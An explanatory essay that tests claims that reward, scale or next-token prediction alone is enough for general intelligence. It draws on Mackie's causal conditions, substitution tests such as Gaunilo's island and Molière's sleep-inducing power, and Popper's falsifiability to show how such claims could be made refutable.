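# Is One Thing Enough for General Intelligence? Testing the Claims Made for Reward, Scale and Prediction

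## What does it mean to say that one thing is enough for general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a human's, unlike a program that can only play chess or recognise faces. Researchers disagree about what it would take to build one. Some expect it to require many ingredients, including methods for reasoning about causes and ideas from the study of human minds. Others have proposed a sufficiency claim, which is a claim that one named factor is enough to produce general intelligence.

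Three sufficiency claims became well known in the early 2020s. One came from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), in which four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour with "most if not all abilities" studied in natural and artificial intelligence.

The best-known version of the claim about scale appeared on Twitter. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. A columnist at the technology site The Next Web was unimpressed, and on 14 May Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, answered, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Three days later the machine learning researcher Alex Dimakis tweeted that "Scale is all you need" might be right, and might hold for general intelligence too. The wording follows the title of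 *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models.

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the case for prediction in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that to predict the next piece of text well, a model has to grasp "the underlying reality" that produced the text.

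### Reward, prediction and scale

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions lead to more reward. The standard description has an agent that makes decisions and an environment that responds to them. At every step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns the next observation along with a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over time. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for Go and chess, the reward stayed at 0 until the game ended and was then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues define the environment unusually broadly, as everything outside the decision-maker, including the agent's own body.

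Language models begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. It learns by next-token prediction, which means guessing the next piece of text (a token, usually a word or part of one) from the text before it. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. At one position, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of about 4.6. Training makes a huge number of small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, each aimed at lowering the average loss.

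Scale means the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate these three quantities to the loss. People also use the word more loosely, to include better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year by multiplying three annual rates: hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms need only a third as much computation for the same result. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down. The third rate measures better methods, so anyone who credits "scale" with all the gains from effective compute is also crediting it with some human ingenuity.

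People who make these claims also disagree about what the factor should be enough for. Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as "the ability to flexibly achieve a variety of goals in different contexts". Dimakis preferred to avoid the term AGI and set a clear test instead, that a machine should pass for human in a ten-minute chat, and called this human-level intelligence "at the short timescale". Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that AGI is an ambiguous term and that the average college undergraduate counts as an AGI. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said the opposite, that a human being is not an AGI. A factor could easily be enough to get a machine through ten minutes of conversation but fall well short of flexible success in any context, so two people who disagree about whether scale is enough may really disagree about what it should be enough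 for.

### Enough, given the rest

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. Citizenship is necessary for voting in most national elections, but it is not sufficient, because a six-year-old citizen cannot vote. A condition can also be sufficient without being necessary. A train may be enough to get a traveller to Paris, for example, but a car would also do. Logically, then, reward and prediction could each be enough for general intelligence. Silver and colleagues reject this possibility, arguing that prediction alone cannot be enough because it gives an agent no principle for choosing actions.

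Very few things are sufficient in the strict sense. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) explains why with the example of a house fire that experts conclude was caused by an electrical short circuit. The short circuit completed a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire, and the other conditions would not have started a fire without it. Those conditions included flammable material nearby, the absence of a good sprinkler in the right spot, and oxygen, which is so obvious that an investigator would not think to list it. The experts therefore do not mean that the short circuit was sufficient by itself. Nor do they mean that it was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight.

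Mackie calls such a factor an inus condition, from the initials of an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. A is an inus condition of a result P when "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. In the example, A is the short circuit. X stands for the fuel, the oxygen and the missing sprinkler, and Y for all the other ways the house might have caught fire.

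Most everyday uses of "enough" mean "enough, given X". In a claim that one factor is enough for intelligence, X is the set of background conditions that the factor needs in order to work. The slogans omit these conditions, but the same people include many of them in their longer statements. Silver and colleagues write of "powerful" agents in "rich" environments. They add that how fast abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the learner's built-in biases, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. De Freitas went on, in the same tweet, to ask for models that are safer and more efficient, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". Sutskever's argument depends on the words "well enough", and at one point he supposes that the underlying network is "smart enough".

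Mackie points out that we know eating sweets causes tooth decay, even though we could not list everything else that has to be in place and some people's teeth resist decay. Similarly, a researcher can have good grounds for holding that scale contributes to intelligence without a complete list of what scale works with. But those grounds don't establish that scale is enough, because that would also mean nothing else needs to be added.

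A claim that one thing is enough can be made true by quietly narrowing the range of cases it covers, so that the other conditions it depends on are taken for granted. In Mackie's account, every causal question has a causal field, the range of cases within which we look for the difference that matters. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer this year and not earlier, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If we ask why he fell ill when other men with the same exposure did not, radiation can't be the answer, because it is now part of the field. Mackie writes that which features go into the field and which count as conditions is "in general an arbitrary matter". If the field is computer programs of any kind, computation alone isn't enough for general intelligence, because a calculator program run on a billion chips is still a calculator. But more computation might be all that separates the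 systems with general intelligence from those without if the field is large neural networks built by an experienced laboratory and trained on most of the internet.

The phrase "all you need" is ambiguous. Mackie remarks in a footnote that calling something "all that's needed" is a natural way of calling it sufficient, but that the phrase literally means it is the only *necessary* condition. The two meanings coincide only if some condition is both necessary and sufficient. Nobody in the debate over scale seems to have intended the literal meaning, which would imply that data isn't needed unless it counts as part of scale.

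### Four readings

With the background conditions specified, "X is enough for general intelligence" can mean at least four things, some much stronger claims than others.

The weakest reading is the in-principle one, that some system, perhaps one nobody can build, would reach general intelligence through the factor. It doesn't specify when this would happen or what resources it would take. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) grants that scale will eventually work but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". Sutskever's "well enough" also allows this reading, since he does not say how good a predictor must be. Silver and colleagues are harder to place because they insist that their agent has limited memory and must act in real time, which rules out an infinitely powerful machine, but allow it to succeed by "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms".

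"Reward Is Enough" mainly uses another reading, in which the one thing is the goal from which abilities follow. It proposes that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. On the paper's account, that one goal explains all of these skills, without a separate goal for each. This hypothesis identifies a goal but doesn't explain how to achieve it, much as "a company exists to make a profit" explains a good deal about companies without helping anyone to run one. The paper separately conjectures that powerful agents which learn by trial and error will in practice develop general intelligence in complex environments. This is a bolder claim, but it comes with no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need.

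The recipe reading, the one that most affects budgets, holds that known methods plus more of the factor will reach general intelligence at a feasible cost. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an essay by a critic of the view, describes it as the claim that we can reach AGI by more or less simply scaling up existing methods, with bigger models, more data and longer training. Dimakis explicitly endorsed a recipe for a more modest goal, expecting a machine to pass the ten-minute test "from scale and existing methods alone".

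Lastly, a speaker may mean that the factor is the one input now in short supply, and that further effort should go there because everything else is in place or improving by itself. De Freitas's use of "now" suggests this meaning. So does Sutskever's explanation to Patel that OpenAI gave up robotics because most progress came from compute and data together, and robots supplied too little data. Claims of this kind can be correct when they are made and later go out of date. By November 2025 Sutskever was telling Patel that the field was moving "from the age of scaling to the age of research". That remark fits the view that computation has become plentiful and ideas scarce, and shouldn't be read as an admission that scale never mattered.

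### Saying one thing and being heard to say another

People easily mistake a claim that something is necessary for a claim that it is sufficient. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised the 10,000-hour rule, which draws on a 1993 study of young musicians and advises anyone who wants to achieve greatness to practise for 10,000 hours. Many readers concluded that this much practice was enough. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Gladwell later protested that practice "isn't a SUFFICIENT condition for success" and that he could play chess for a hundred years without becoming a grandmaster. He said he meant that natural ability needs a huge investment of time before it shows, which is a claim of necessity and easy to defend.

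The recipe reading holds up less well. When psychologists at Case Western Reserve University repeated the study with three groups of 13 violinists, the least accomplished had practised for about 6,000 hours before the age of 20, while the good and the best had both averaged about 11,000, so hours of practice did not distinguish the good from the best. Ralf Krampe, who co-wrote the 1993 study, still considers deliberate practice by far the most important factor, but he says that teachers, family support and the type of practice also mattered, and these are the background conditions. On the short-supply reading, "practice is all you need" is good advice for a gifted pupil who has a fine teacher but habitually skips practice.

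De Freitas's tweet was read in a similar way. In the *Independent*, Cuthbertson (2022), *‘The Game is Over’*, ran under a headline that described DeepMind as "on verge of achieving human-level AI", and the article said that Gato only needed to be made bigger. Yet the same article reports that when Dimakis asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human, de Freitas replied, "Far still." Henney (2022), in *Scaling False Peaks*, also took the message to be that AGI was now "a simple matter of scaling", while allowing that some research remained. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but conceded that the name was "not entirely fair", since de Freitas knew that bigger models alone would not be enough. Readers were not solely to blame, because de Freitas invited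 the recipe reading by announcing that the game was over, even though the unsolved problems he then listed left him able to defend a weaker one.

Critics can exploit the same vagueness. In late 2025 Marcus, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, declared that the slogan had failed. He was explicitly arguing against the narrow claim that scaling large language models would by itself produce AGI, and he held that such systems would never be reliable enough. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues could point to AI systems that had found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results are hard to reconcile with a general dismissal of what scaled-up systems can do. But they do not show that scaling alone is enough, because the systems also had better algorithms and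 new training methods.

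## How can replacing one word show that a claim says nothing?

The claim "Scale is enough for general intelligence" may be true or false, or the word "scale" may make no difference to it. The substitution test checks for this by replacing the key term of a claim or argument with another. If nothing changes, the original term added nothing. The test draws on two old complaints, that some arguments prove too much and that some explanations merely rename what they explain.

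### Gaunilo's island

In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God exists by definition. He defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive of and held that existing is greater than not existing, so a God who did not exist would not fit the definition. A monk named Gaunilo replaced God with a perfect island in the argument. By the same reasoning, the island must exist too. There is no such island, so something must be wrong with Anselm's argument, even if it is hard to say what.

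An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something known to be false or absurd. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013). The argument that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove God's existence would also mean that you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot, because nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence either. Yet most people feel free not to believe in Bigfoot. Alexander likes the tactic because it is quick. He describes using it to reject an argument about abortion in five seconds, without having to work out what it means to will something or what we owe to people who do not exist yet.

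The drawback, as one of his readers pointed out, is that the tactic shows that an argument has a flaw but not where. In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi separates three diagnoses. If Anselm's conclusion follows from his premises, at least one premise is false, perhaps the one that existing things are greater than imaginary ones. If the premises are all true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. If the argument was only meant to give some reason for its conclusion, the island example shows that the reason is not conclusive.

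This last diagnosis is much milder than the other two. Alexander's readers discussed a father who tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She replies that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Her counterexample would refute a proof, but the father can answer that criminals are bad influences more often than other people are, so the boyfriend's being a criminal is still some evidence. Many people who believe in scale argue in the same way from a record of past success, and a single awkward parallel does not refute their case.

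None of the diagnoses shows that the original conclusion is false. God may exist even if Anselm's argument for it is hopeless.

### Sleep-inducing powers

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a panel of doctors examines a candidate for their profession. One doctor asks why opium induces sleep, and the candidate answers that it contains "a sleep-inducing power". Another asks why rhubarb and senna purge the bile, and he answers that they contain "a purgative power". The chorus is delighted with both answers. Each answer only takes the effect named in the question and puts "power" after it, so the candidate could answer every question this way without knowing anything about the drug beyond what the examiner has told him.

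The doctors also describe patients with toothache, fever, paralysis and many other complaints, and he prescribes an enema and a purge for each. When one of them asks what to do if the patient doesn't recover, he prescribes the same again, repeatedly.

According to Legg (1999), in *Extension, intension and dormitive virtue*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that abstractions such as opium's sleep-inducing power were a crucial step in much ordinary reasoning. Saying that opium has a power to bring on sleep places the cause in the drug, rather than in the patient's expectations or the doctor's soothing voice. That gives chemists something to look for, and they did eventually extract morphine. The candidate's mistake was to name the power as if he had already found the cause.

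Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) makes a similar complaint about a modern word, "emergent". People call a system's behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of many simpler parts, as an ant colony's behaviour arises from what individual ants do. Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, objects that this description fits everything larger than a quark. He had often heard people say "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" as though that explained intelligence. He argues that someone who accepts this statement can make no new predictions and has learned nothing new about real minds.

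Yudkowsky suggests two exercises. The first is to delete the word "emergent" and see whether the meaning of the sentence changes. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and it is hard to see what was lost. The second is to replace "emergent" with "magical", the word he says people relied on before, which gives "human intelligence is a magical product of neurons firing". He then asks whether the "emergent" and "magical" versions fit exactly the same set of outcomes. If they do, a believer in emergence and a believer in magic should expect to see the same things when they look at a brain.

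Yudkowsky does not call this a substitution test, and he applies it only to statements offered as explanations. Sufficiency claims usually come with an argument, so testing them takes a little more than replacing a word.

### Three swaps

People might argue, "Practice is enough to make a chess grandmaster, because every grandmaster has practised for thousands of hours." This argument contains a cause, an outcome and reasoning that connects them, and three replacements are useful to try.

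| What to replace | What the example becomes |
|---|---|
| The cause, in the conclusion only | "Sleep is enough to make a chess grandmaster." |
| The cause, throughout the argument | "Sleep is enough to make a chess grandmaster, because every grandmaster has slept for thousands of hours." |
| The outcome, throughout the argument | "Practice is enough to win the Olympic 100 metres, because every winner has practised for thousands of hours." |

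Replacing the cause in the conclusion tests whether the claim has any content. Here, replacing "practice" with "sleep" turned a debatable claim into a silly one, so the word "practice" matters and the claim does have content. If the new sentence had been just as believable and fitted the same outcomes, the claim would have given no reason to choose practice over sleep.

Replacing the cause throughout an argument tests its reasoning. One argument is that practice is enough to make a grandmaster because every grandmaster has practised for thousands of hours. Every grandmaster has also slept for thousands of hours, but sleep is not enough to make one. Since the same reasoning leads from a true premise to a false conclusion about sleep, it does not establish that practice is enough either. At most it shows that practice is necessary.

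When the replacement is not obviously insufficient, the swap shows less. Pascal's Wager is the argument that we should believe in God because we gain eternal salvation if he exists and lose very little if he doesn't. As Mizrahi notes, critics put other gods in God's place. The argument works equally well for any deity who promises eternal rewards, and nobody can believe in all of them at once. The swap shows that Pascal's argument gave him no reason to prefer his god, though not that he chose the wrong one.

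Replacing the outcome in a claim shows whether the same reasoning would support other outcomes just as well. Thousands of hours of practice explain losing the Olympic 100 metres final as well as they explain winning it, because all eight finalists have practised that much and seven of them lose. Gaunilo replaced the outcome in this way when he used Anselm's reasoning about the existence of God to argue for the existence of a perfect island.

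The claim about practice passes the check on its conclusion, so it has content. But it fails both checks on its argument, so the argument gives no reason to believe it. Conversely, a claim can have an excellent argument and still be useless.

### True and useless

Humans are generally intelligent, so the claim "The laws of physics are enough for general intelligence" is true unless something non-physical is at work in the brain. But the claim stays true if we replace "general intelligence" with "traffic jams" or "the rings of Saturn". The same laws hold inside a brick and inside a brain, so an engineer needs to know how to arrange the matter, and the claim gives no information about that.

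There is a good argument for "Blind search with unlimited time is enough" too. Every computer program is a string of ones and zeros. A machine could test all the strings in order of length, running them in turns so that one that never finishes does not hold up the rest. If any program is generally intelligent, the search will eventually reach it. But the search could take far too long. There are about 10^301 strings of exactly 1,000 bits, the length of only 125 characters of text. A machine that had tested a billion billion programs a second since the Big Bang would have finished only those up to 14 characters long. The claim also leaves out the background condition that the searcher needs some way to recognise general intelligence when it finds it.

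The third example is "a large enough lookup table is enough". A lookup table is a list that pairs every possible input with an output. In principle, such a table could get a machine through the ten-minute conversation that Dimakis proposed as a test, because it would contain a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. Suppose the judge types 1,000 characters, each a letter or a space. There are 27^1,000 possible sequences, or about 10^1,431, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

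A bigger problem than the lookup table's size is that somebody would have to fill in the good replies, since nearly all tables of that size are full of gibberish. "A large enough table is enough" is true only in the sense that one of the possible tables of that size would work, which does not mean that building a large table will produce intelligence.

If time and size are unlimited, "the laws of physics are enough for general intelligence" stays just as true when "the laws of physics" is replaced with "blind search" or "a lookup table". Accepting all three claims would not help a laboratory decide what to do next year, because they are only claims about what is possible in principle. The replacement matters once the cost is limited. "Blind search is enough, on a budget of ten billion dollars" is certainly false, while people can disagree about "scaling up language models is enough, on a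 budget of ten billion dollars". The same words can therefore fail the test on the in-principle reading and pass it on the recipe reading, so anyone testing a claim about reward, scale or prediction has to settle first which reading is meant.

### Where the test can mislead

Two different causes can both be sufficient. Drowning is enough to kill a person, and so is a fall from a tenth-floor window. Swapping one for the other keeps the sentence true, but both claims are still informative because most other replacements, such as a haircut, would make the sentence false. Trying just one replacement is therefore a mistake, and the best ones to try are those that ought to fail. The original term seems to add nothing only when almost anything can replace it. Similarly, showing that the case for prediction is exactly as good as the case for reward doesn't refute either of them.

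The swapped version may also not be truly parallel to the original. One of Alexander's readers argued that the charge of proving too much always rests on an analogy, and that analogies can be wrong. Anselm made the same kind of objection when he replied to Gaunilo that his own reasoning applied only to the greatest thing conceivable, not to the greatest island or the greatest anything else.

The test often becomes useful when people argue about the analogy. Another exchange under Alexander's post began with the argument that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves. By that reasoning, marriage would be wrong too, because some husbands beat their wives. A reader answered that a wife can leave a violent husband, whereas a slave has no way out. That is a fair reply, but it changes the argument. The reason slavery is wrong is now that slaves are trapped with people who may beat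 them, which is a better reason than the original one. Similarly, a defender who says that practice differs from sleep because players who practise can see and correct their mistakes has named feedback as a background condition that practice needs in order to be enough.

A defender can also accept the conclusion that the critic thought absurd. *One Man's Modus Ponens* describes this as a general feature of logical argument. If a conclusion follows from some premises, one person will accept the premises and therefore the conclusion, while another will reject the conclusion and therefore one of the premises. Logic alone can't settle which of them is right. A commenter on Alexander's post assumed that nobody would count the sexual exploitation of destitute women by rich men as an argument against private property. A Marxist replied that communists had been making that argument for a couple of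 centuries. People differ on what they find absurd, so the best swaps lead to a conclusion that both sides already reject.

### Does "emergence" rule anything out?

Yudkowsky's own example, the word "emergent", turned out to be harder to dismiss than he expected. Many readers of his essay answered that it does exclude something. They said that calling life or intelligence emergent means that it needs no designer, and no vital force added to the ordinary parts. One of them gave the example of beehives. People once thought that the queen directed the colony, but the order comes from thousands of bees each responding to what is around them. Another reader said that a ten-car pile-up explains the traffic jam behind it, but some jams have no such cause and come from the way many drivers react to one another.

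Yudkowsky still asked what emergence *isn't*. When a reader offered superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance, as a perfect example of emergence, he agreed but added that *non*-superconductivity was an example too. If a word applies to both a thing and its opposite, it rules nothing out. A later reader disagreed with him, arguing that a lump of non-superconducting material consists of smaller lumps that don't superconduct either, so nothing new appears at the level of the whole. Someone else then pointed out that the two might be talking about different things. Ordinary conduction, which is one way of not superconducting, is also emergent, but the mere absence of superconductivity is not.

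Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who defended the word "emergence" defined it differently, and a reader replied that the same is true of "intelligence". The argument continued in 2025, when *Emergence Spirals* offered new, more measurable definitions of emergence. One reader objected that this did not answer Yudkowsky, because giving a better concept the old name doesn't help the people who were using the old concept badly. The same reader had searched the web for "the power of emergence" and quickly found a popular science writer calling emergence "something magical". Others thought the writer was speaking figuratively, and he did go on to describe how an ant colony works.

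The defenders seem to be right that the word has some content, but whether that content is useful depends on what the listener already believes. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires a soul learns something about the speaker's position from "intelligence emerges from neurons", or even from "the laws of physics are enough". A neuroscientist who already doesn't believe in souls learns nothing from either claim, and still does not know how neurons produce intelligence.

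Yudkowsky's essay allows for this. He accepts saying that one thing "emerges from" another when a specific model follows, with parts whose workings we can examine. For example, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, and general relativity describes exactly how. Chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, and quantum electrodynamics supplies the detail. He objects to using the noun "emergence" in place of such a model, as if a physicist were to explain gravity by "arisence".

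A contributor to *The Reality of Emergence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explained why the difference matters to anyone building an intelligent machine. "Consciousness emerges from neurons" can mean that at least one system of a hundred billion neurons is conscious, which is true, since human brains are. It can also mean that any sufficiently large number of neurons, connected at random, will eventually become conscious. Only the second version is a sufficiency claim, and it is the only one a builder can act on, by adding more neurons. If consciousness fails to appear, the builder can always say that there were too few neurons or that the simulation was too slow, and try again with more neurons or more speed.

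## What would make a claim of this kind refutable?

The claim made by the builder who keeps adding neurons can't be refuted, because it asserts only that a certain kind of system is possible. "Some system that maximises reward would become generally intelligent" has the same form. One success would prove it, but failures can't refute it because there are always more systems to try.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1959) argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a bare claim that something exists can be proved but not refuted. One white raven would prove that there are white ravens, but no number of black ravens would contradict the claim, because nobody can search the whole of space and time for a white one. Laws of nature, by contrast, can be refuted but not proved. The law of conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", which a single working machine would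 refute, but which no number of failed machines could prove. Popper therefore classed bare existence claims as metaphysics, not science. He later gave the example of a theory that some sequence of Latin verses, spoken in the right way at the right time and place, will make the Devil appear. A lifetime of failed recitations would not refute this theory, since the verses may have been the wrong ones.

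Critics of these claims often make the more easily refuted claim. "No system built by scaling alone will ever be generally intelligent" is a prohibition, like the law against perpetual motion, so one counterexample would refute it. But critics can also avoid refutation by deciding, after a success, that the system had help from something besides scale or that it isn't really intelligent.

An existence claim can become testable if a good theory supports it. The periodic table implied that element 72 existed, but according to Popper every search for it failed until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. Chemists then knew what to look for, and found hafnium. Similarly, the claim that some large enough model would be intelligent would become more interesting if its supporters had a theory that predicted how large the model would need to be, and what people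 would observe as models approached that size.

### How "sufficiently" weakens a claim

The recipe reading is supposed to be bolder than a bare existence claim, but a few common phrases can turn it back into one. TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) quotes Silver and colleagues' argument that maximising reward should be enough to yield artificial general intelligence if an agent's stream of experience is "sufficiently rich". Another TechTalks article quotes them as saying that a "sufficiently powerful and general" agent "may ultimately" give rise to intelligence. Sutskever's "well enough" can have the same effect.

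Suppose someone states as a law that "any sufficiently powerful agent in a sufficiently rich environment will become intelligent", and we find a powerful agent that stays stupid in a rich environment. A defender of the law can reply that the agent was not powerful enough or that its environment was too simple. If the only way to tell whether an agent is sufficiently powerful is to see whether it becomes intelligent, the claim means only that some level of power would be enough.

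Popper criticised the same move in a dispute about lead. The philosopher Cornelius treated lead's melting point, which he put at about 335°C, as part of the definition of lead. A metal that resembled lead in every other way but melted at a different temperature would then not be lead, so no experiment could prove the statement wrong. Popper answered that the statement was about the element with atomic number 82, whatever anyone calls it, and that it could turn out to be false. His version can be tested because we can determine a metal's atomic number without melting it. "Sufficiently powerful" needs an equivalent, such as a number of parameters or an amount of computation, that we can measure before we know how clever the agent is.

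Silver and colleagues were proposing a hypothesis, and "may ultimately" is a fair way to word one. That wording becomes a problem when somebody uses the hypothesis as a reason to expect results from a particular project.

### What a claim rules out

Popper held that the more a claim rules out, the more informative it is. He wrote of laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" rules out nothing, so it is useless as a forecast. "It will rain here tomorrow" rules out a dry day, and "it will rain here before noon tomorrow" also rules out a dry morning followed by a wet afternoon. Each forecast is more informative than the one before it and easier to refute.

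"Larger models will gain new abilities" rules out very little, since it doesn't specify which abilities or when, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, reject it as unfalsifiable for that reason. But predictions about new abilities can be more specific. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) predicted that a trait it calls "advice restraint" would emerge in the mid-sized models of four proprietary families. It didn't emerge there in any of the four. The paper also warns that when a score doesn't rise with size, the measurement may be broken, or even the smallest model may already pass.

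Few claims about machine learning completely rule out any result. Training runs can fail for mundane reasons, such as a software bug, and Popper counted a theory as refuted only if other people could reproduce the failure. A more realistic test is to compare how probable each result would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if a rival claim were true.

Suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of passing some test if a sharp claim is true, and a 0.3 probability if the rival claim is true. The probabilities of failure are then 0.2 and 0.7. A pass is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely under the sharp claim as under the rival. A failure is 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5, times as likely under the rival. The table adds a vague claim, which gives no more reason than the rival to expect a pass.

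| Claim | Probability of a pass | Probability of a failure | What a pass does, compared with the rival | What a failure does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp claim | 0.8 | 0.2 | Favours it by 2.7 to 1 | Counts against it by 3.5 to 1 |
| Vague claim | 0.3 | 0.7 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rival | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | – |

Someone who starts out thinking the sharp claim and its rival are equally likely should give the sharp claim a probability of about 73% after a pass and 22% after a failure. Someone comparing the vague claim with the rival should stay at 50% after either result, so the test can't support the vague claim or count against it.

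Under each claim, the probabilities of a pass and a failure must add up to 1, so the two outcomes can't both support the claim. If a supporter of scale would take a pass as proof that scale works and a failure as proof that we need more of it, at least one of those inferences is wrong.

How strongly a pass can support a claim depends mostly on how probable the rival claim made it. The rival gave a pass a probability of 0.3, so even if the sharp claim had made a pass certain, the result would have favoured it by only 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3 to 1. If the rival had given a pass a probability of 0.02, the sharp claim's actual probability of 0.8 would have been enough for a ratio of 40 to 1. Ratios from independent passes multiply, so three passes at 2.7 to 1 favour the claim by about 19 to 1. But three exams that test nearly the same skill are not independent, and together they may be worth little more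 than one.

Popper would have objected to this use of probability, because he denied that evidence makes general theories more probable. But the arithmetic supports his view that a success counts in favour of a claim only if the claim could have failed the test.

### A claim that can fail

A refutable sufficiency claim can have the following form:

*Method M, given only inputs I and budget B, passes test T by date D.*

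Here is an invented example. A laboratory trains a model by next-token prediction and then by the reinforcement learning methods it had published by the end of 2026 (M). It uses only text, images and video that existed on that date (I), and it spends at most $5 billion on computation (B). An outside panel then picks ten office jobs at random, and the model does each one remotely for three months alongside newly hired people. In at least eight of the jobs, supervisors who don't know which worker is the model rate it at least as highly as the median new hire (T). The trial ends by 31 December 2028 (D).

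A model that does well in only six of the jobs would refute this claim. So would a model that fails after $5 billion of training and succeeds after $8 billion. The claim can be refuted because it has limits. Popper's existence claims are irrefutable because they have no limits in space or time, so nobody can finish searching. "There is a white raven in this cage" is also an existence claim, but we can refute it by looking in the cage.

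Popper wanted theories to be definite enough that nobody could add a new assumption without others noticing. If the claim did not specify M, the laboratory could invent a better learning method in 2028 and credit the result to scale. If it did not specify I, the laboratory could pay experts to write thousands of worked examples of each job, and some of the intelligence the system showed would come from those experts.

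The test is the hardest part to get right. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel argues that recent reports of general intelligence in language models do not meet Popper's standard. One reason he gives is that outsiders can't search the training data to check whether a model's finding is new. Choosing the test tasks at random after training would reduce this difficulty, as would setting an unsolved mathematics problem, since nobody could have put the answer in the training data.

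The test should also be too hard for a system with much less of the factor. If a model trained for $50 million could do the ten jobs equally well, a pass by the $5 billion model would be impressive but would give us no reason to think the other $4.95 billion had helped.

The template has two limits. If no laboratory spends the money by the stated date, the claim remains untested. And a failure refutes only the version that somebody wrote down, so a supporter can propose another with a budget of $50 billion and a date of 2032. That is a legitimate new claim, but the old one was still wrong, and it is worth counting how many versions have failed.

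### Which ingredient was responsible?

Suppose the model passes. People who believe in prediction will credit the pretraining, those who believe in reward will credit the reinforcement learning, and those who believe in scale will credit the $5 billion. The success can't settle the argument, because the model had all three, as well as good engineers and training data from most of the internet. In Mackie's terms, each group has picked out one part of a set of conditions that was sufficient as a whole.

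Researchers usually separate the effects of different ingredients with an ablation study, in which they remove one ingredient, retrain the system and measure what it has lost. Suppose the full system completes 80 of 100 tasks, but completes 45 when trained without reinforcement learning and 79 when trained without video. With everything else in place, reinforcement learning mattered a lot and video hardly at all. Popper quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl's advice that a test should be as sensitive as possible to the question at issue and as insensitive as possible to the questions around it. An ablation study follows this advice by changing one ingredient while holding the others fixed.

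The words "with everything else in place" matter because two ingredients can substitute for each other. If video and still images teach a model the same facts about how objects move, removing only one makes no difference, and it is easy to conclude that neither matters until somebody removes both. Conversely, if removing either pretraining or reinforcement learning makes the system useless, each appears to be responsible for the entire result.

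Testing every combination would resolve this, but ten ingredients have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Removing them one at a time takes only eleven training runs, including one for the full system, but even that is far too many at $5 billion each. Laboratories can run the comparison on small models instead if they assume that large models behave the same way. That assumption is awkward in a debate about scale because one side argues that large models are different.

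Removing an ingredient can only show whether the system needed it. To test whether an ingredient is *enough*, researchers have to keep it and remove the others. If scale is enough, a laboratory should be able to replace its best learning algorithm with a plain one, select its data less carefully, and recover the same abilities by using more computation. Needing three times as much would support reading the claim as a practical recipe. If the plain version needs a million times as much, scale may still be enough in principle, but nobody can build a system that way.

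### When is it reasonable to hold on?

The cause of a failure is as hard to identify as the cause of a success. If the model does badly in its ten jobs, the reason could be poor data, a bug, an unfair panel or a mistake in the basic idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) connects this problem with Pierre Duhem, who noticed that theories generally yield predictions only with the help of other assumptions. When a prediction fails, we can deduce that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false, but not which.

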